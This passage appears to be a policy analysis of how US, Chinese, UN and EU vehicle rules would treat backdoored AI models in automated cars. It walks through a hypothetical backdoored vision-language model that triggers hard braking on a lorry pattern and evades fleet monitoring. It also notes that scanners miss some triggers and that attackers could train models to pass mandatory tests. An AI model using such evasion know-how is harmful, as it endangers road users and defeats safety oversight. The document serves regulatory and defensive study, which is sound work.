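Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specific to automated driving was in force. NHTSA had asked for comments on the draft template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The US voted for the template in June, and under the 1998 agreement behind it, each member is expected to begin adopting it or explain why it can't. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes the agency's review of 81 existing safety standards to see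 how they apply to vehicles with unusual designs.

A national security rule issued in January 2025 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deals more directly with where software comes from. It prohibits carmakers from knowingly selling cars that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on importing connectivity hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule covers vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds.

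The US federal regulations in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025) apply to software that directly enables a car's wireless connections or automated driving. Abbatiello, Gevarter and Zeng's slides for BIS (*Connected Vehicles Final Rule*) define automated driving as Level 3 and above.

The text does not mention AI models or weights, so its effect on a Chinese open-weight model depends on general definitions. The table gives the most likely reading.

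| How a US carmaker uses the Chinese model | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes a 2025 release for a Level 3 car and keeps the result private | Allowed, because the rule exempts components from before 17 March 2026 that no Chinese or Russian company has altered since |
| Does the same with a release from summer 2026 | Barred, if weights count as software |
| Uses it only to label recordings or train a smaller model | Outside the rule, because the model never runs in the car |
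| Fine-tunes any release for a Level 2 system | Outside the part on automated driving |

The rule exempts open-source software, but the exemption probably wouldn't help in the second case because it requires the complete human-readable source code, and published weights are not source code. A carmaker also loses the exemption if it modifies open-source software and keeps the result private. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule* describes later guidance on covered software but does not mention any on weights. A carmaker that wants certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which normally takes up to 60 days.

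Chinese base models can reach American cars through American suppliers. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 is built on the company's Cosmos-Reason series. According to NVIDIA's model card, the company made the first model in that series by further training Qwen2.5-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-VL came out in early 2025, so the date exemption would probably cover it.

Carmakers covered by the rule must file a declaration at least 60 days before the first sale of each model year. They must also keep records that identify the author and supplier of proprietary additions to the software. These records could help trace a backdoor to its source, but the rule doesn't require anyone to test how the model behaves. It would therefore allow a backdoored model from an American supplier, even though it would bar a harmless one from a banned supplier.

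### China

China's mandatory cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like R155, it requires a cybersecurity management system, and it adds specific tests of a vehicle's communications, updates and stored data. Those tests would not trigger a backdoor hidden in a model's weights.

China published GB 44721:2026, its standard for Level 3 and 4 automated driving, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China planned to build its standards on the UN template, with more detailed technical requirements. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 driver assistance in September 2025.

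### A backdoored update, from approval to court

Suppose a European carmaker gets approval in early 2027 for a Level 3 motorway system that uses a VLM the carmaker fine-tuned from downloaded weights. That autumn, the carmaker switches to a newer base model that contains a backdoor. The car now brakes hard whenever its cameras detect a particular pattern on the back of a lorry.

**Approval.** The carmaker must assess the update under R156 and notify the authority of changes that affect cybersecurity. The authority can accept the existing approval or ask for more tests. The new model drives slightly better than the old one on the carmaker's validation routes. The file covers the supplier and the secure update process, and nothing in it looks wrong, so the carmaker releases the update.

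**Incident reports.** Suppose 200,000 cars each use the system for an hour a day, which is 73 million hours a year. If the pattern appears by chance once in a million hours, the backdoor causes 73 hard stops a year. If ordinary errors cause a needless hard stop every 10,000 hours, they cause 7,300 a year. The backdoor adds 1% to that number, so the carmaker's monitoring would probably miss it.

A serious crash would attract more attention. Under R185, the carmaker must report significant safety events, and the report would probably describe needless braking. R155 requires a report on cyberattacks at least once a year, but nobody would have reason to call the crash an attack yet. In the US, NHTSA ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it revised the order in 2025. Such reports can show a cluster of similar crashes, but not why the model braked.

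R185 requires a recorder for safety-relevant data. Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would make this data, including when the system was switched on and off, retrievable through a standard electronic interface. The recorder could therefore show when the software was driving. The software's identification number could show which version it was, which could then be used to find the model's weights.

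To find the backdoor, an investigator would also need the camera images, any text given to the model and the random seed. R155 requires enough forensic data to analyse attempted or successful cyberattacks, but it does not list what to keep. A carmaker that planned for network intrusions might store message logs and delete the images. With the images, an engineer could edit out the pattern on the lorry and run the model again.

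Authorities can act before they find the backdoor. EU law requires a carmaker to correct a vehicle that poses a serious risk and to inform the authorities. In the US, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars for free. The repair can be a software update, as in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars over how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention.

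The greater danger is that the carmaker mistakes the braking for an ordinary error and retrains the model on more motorway scenes, which could leave the backdoor in place. Going back to the older base model would work in this case because the backdoor came with the newer one. The authority could also withdraw the approval if it found that the carmaker had not met R155.

**Liability.** The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the carmaker was careless. A court can order the carmaker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the carmaker refuses. The carmaker can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker who planted the backdoor.

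The carmaker's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though the directive lets countries restrict this defence. Published scanners weaken it, but they miss some backdoors, so a court would have to decide whether a scanner could have found this one. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business. If a hobbyist published the base model, the carmaker would probably bear the whole cost. A commercial supplier could share the liability as the maker of a defective component.

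In the US, most claims would fall under state law, so results could differ from state to state. A victim might argue that the design was defective or that the carmaker was negligent in choosing or testing the model.

### General duties or tests for models

The argument for relying on general duties is strongest under R155, which already requires carmakers to assess every relevant risk, manage their suppliers and test their protections. A backdoored model is a relevant risk from a supplier. General wording also lasts longer. If a 2019 regulation had required Neural Cleanse, carmakers would now have to run a scanner that missed most colour-triggered backdoors in Guo and colleagues' tests on VLMs. Attackers could also study a mandatory test and train their models to pass it.

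One argument for specific tests is that carmakers can meet general duties in very different ways. Two carmakers could both satisfy R155 even if one searched its model for triggers and the other only filed a supplier's questionnaire. Conventional security checks look for altered files, stolen keys and known bugs, and a model that learned its backdoor in training may show none of these. Fernández Llorca (2025) notes that AI brings new uncertainties to driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in UN talks on a draft resolution about AI in vehicles, one delegate proposed describing how to use the UN's existing testing approach to assess AI.

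The two positions can be combined. An approval authority must refuse approval to a carmaker that has not considered every threat in R155's annex. Adding poisoned training data and backdoored models to that list would force every carmaker to address them without legally requiring a particular scanner. Carmakers would have to record where their weights and data came from, what they searched for and what the search could have missed.

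A scanner like HalluProbe needs only about half an hour per model, so time is a weak objection to requiring a basic scan. Deciding how much weight to give a clean result is harder. An authority that accepts a clean scan as proof of safety could leave the public less protected than if it had kept asking questions.
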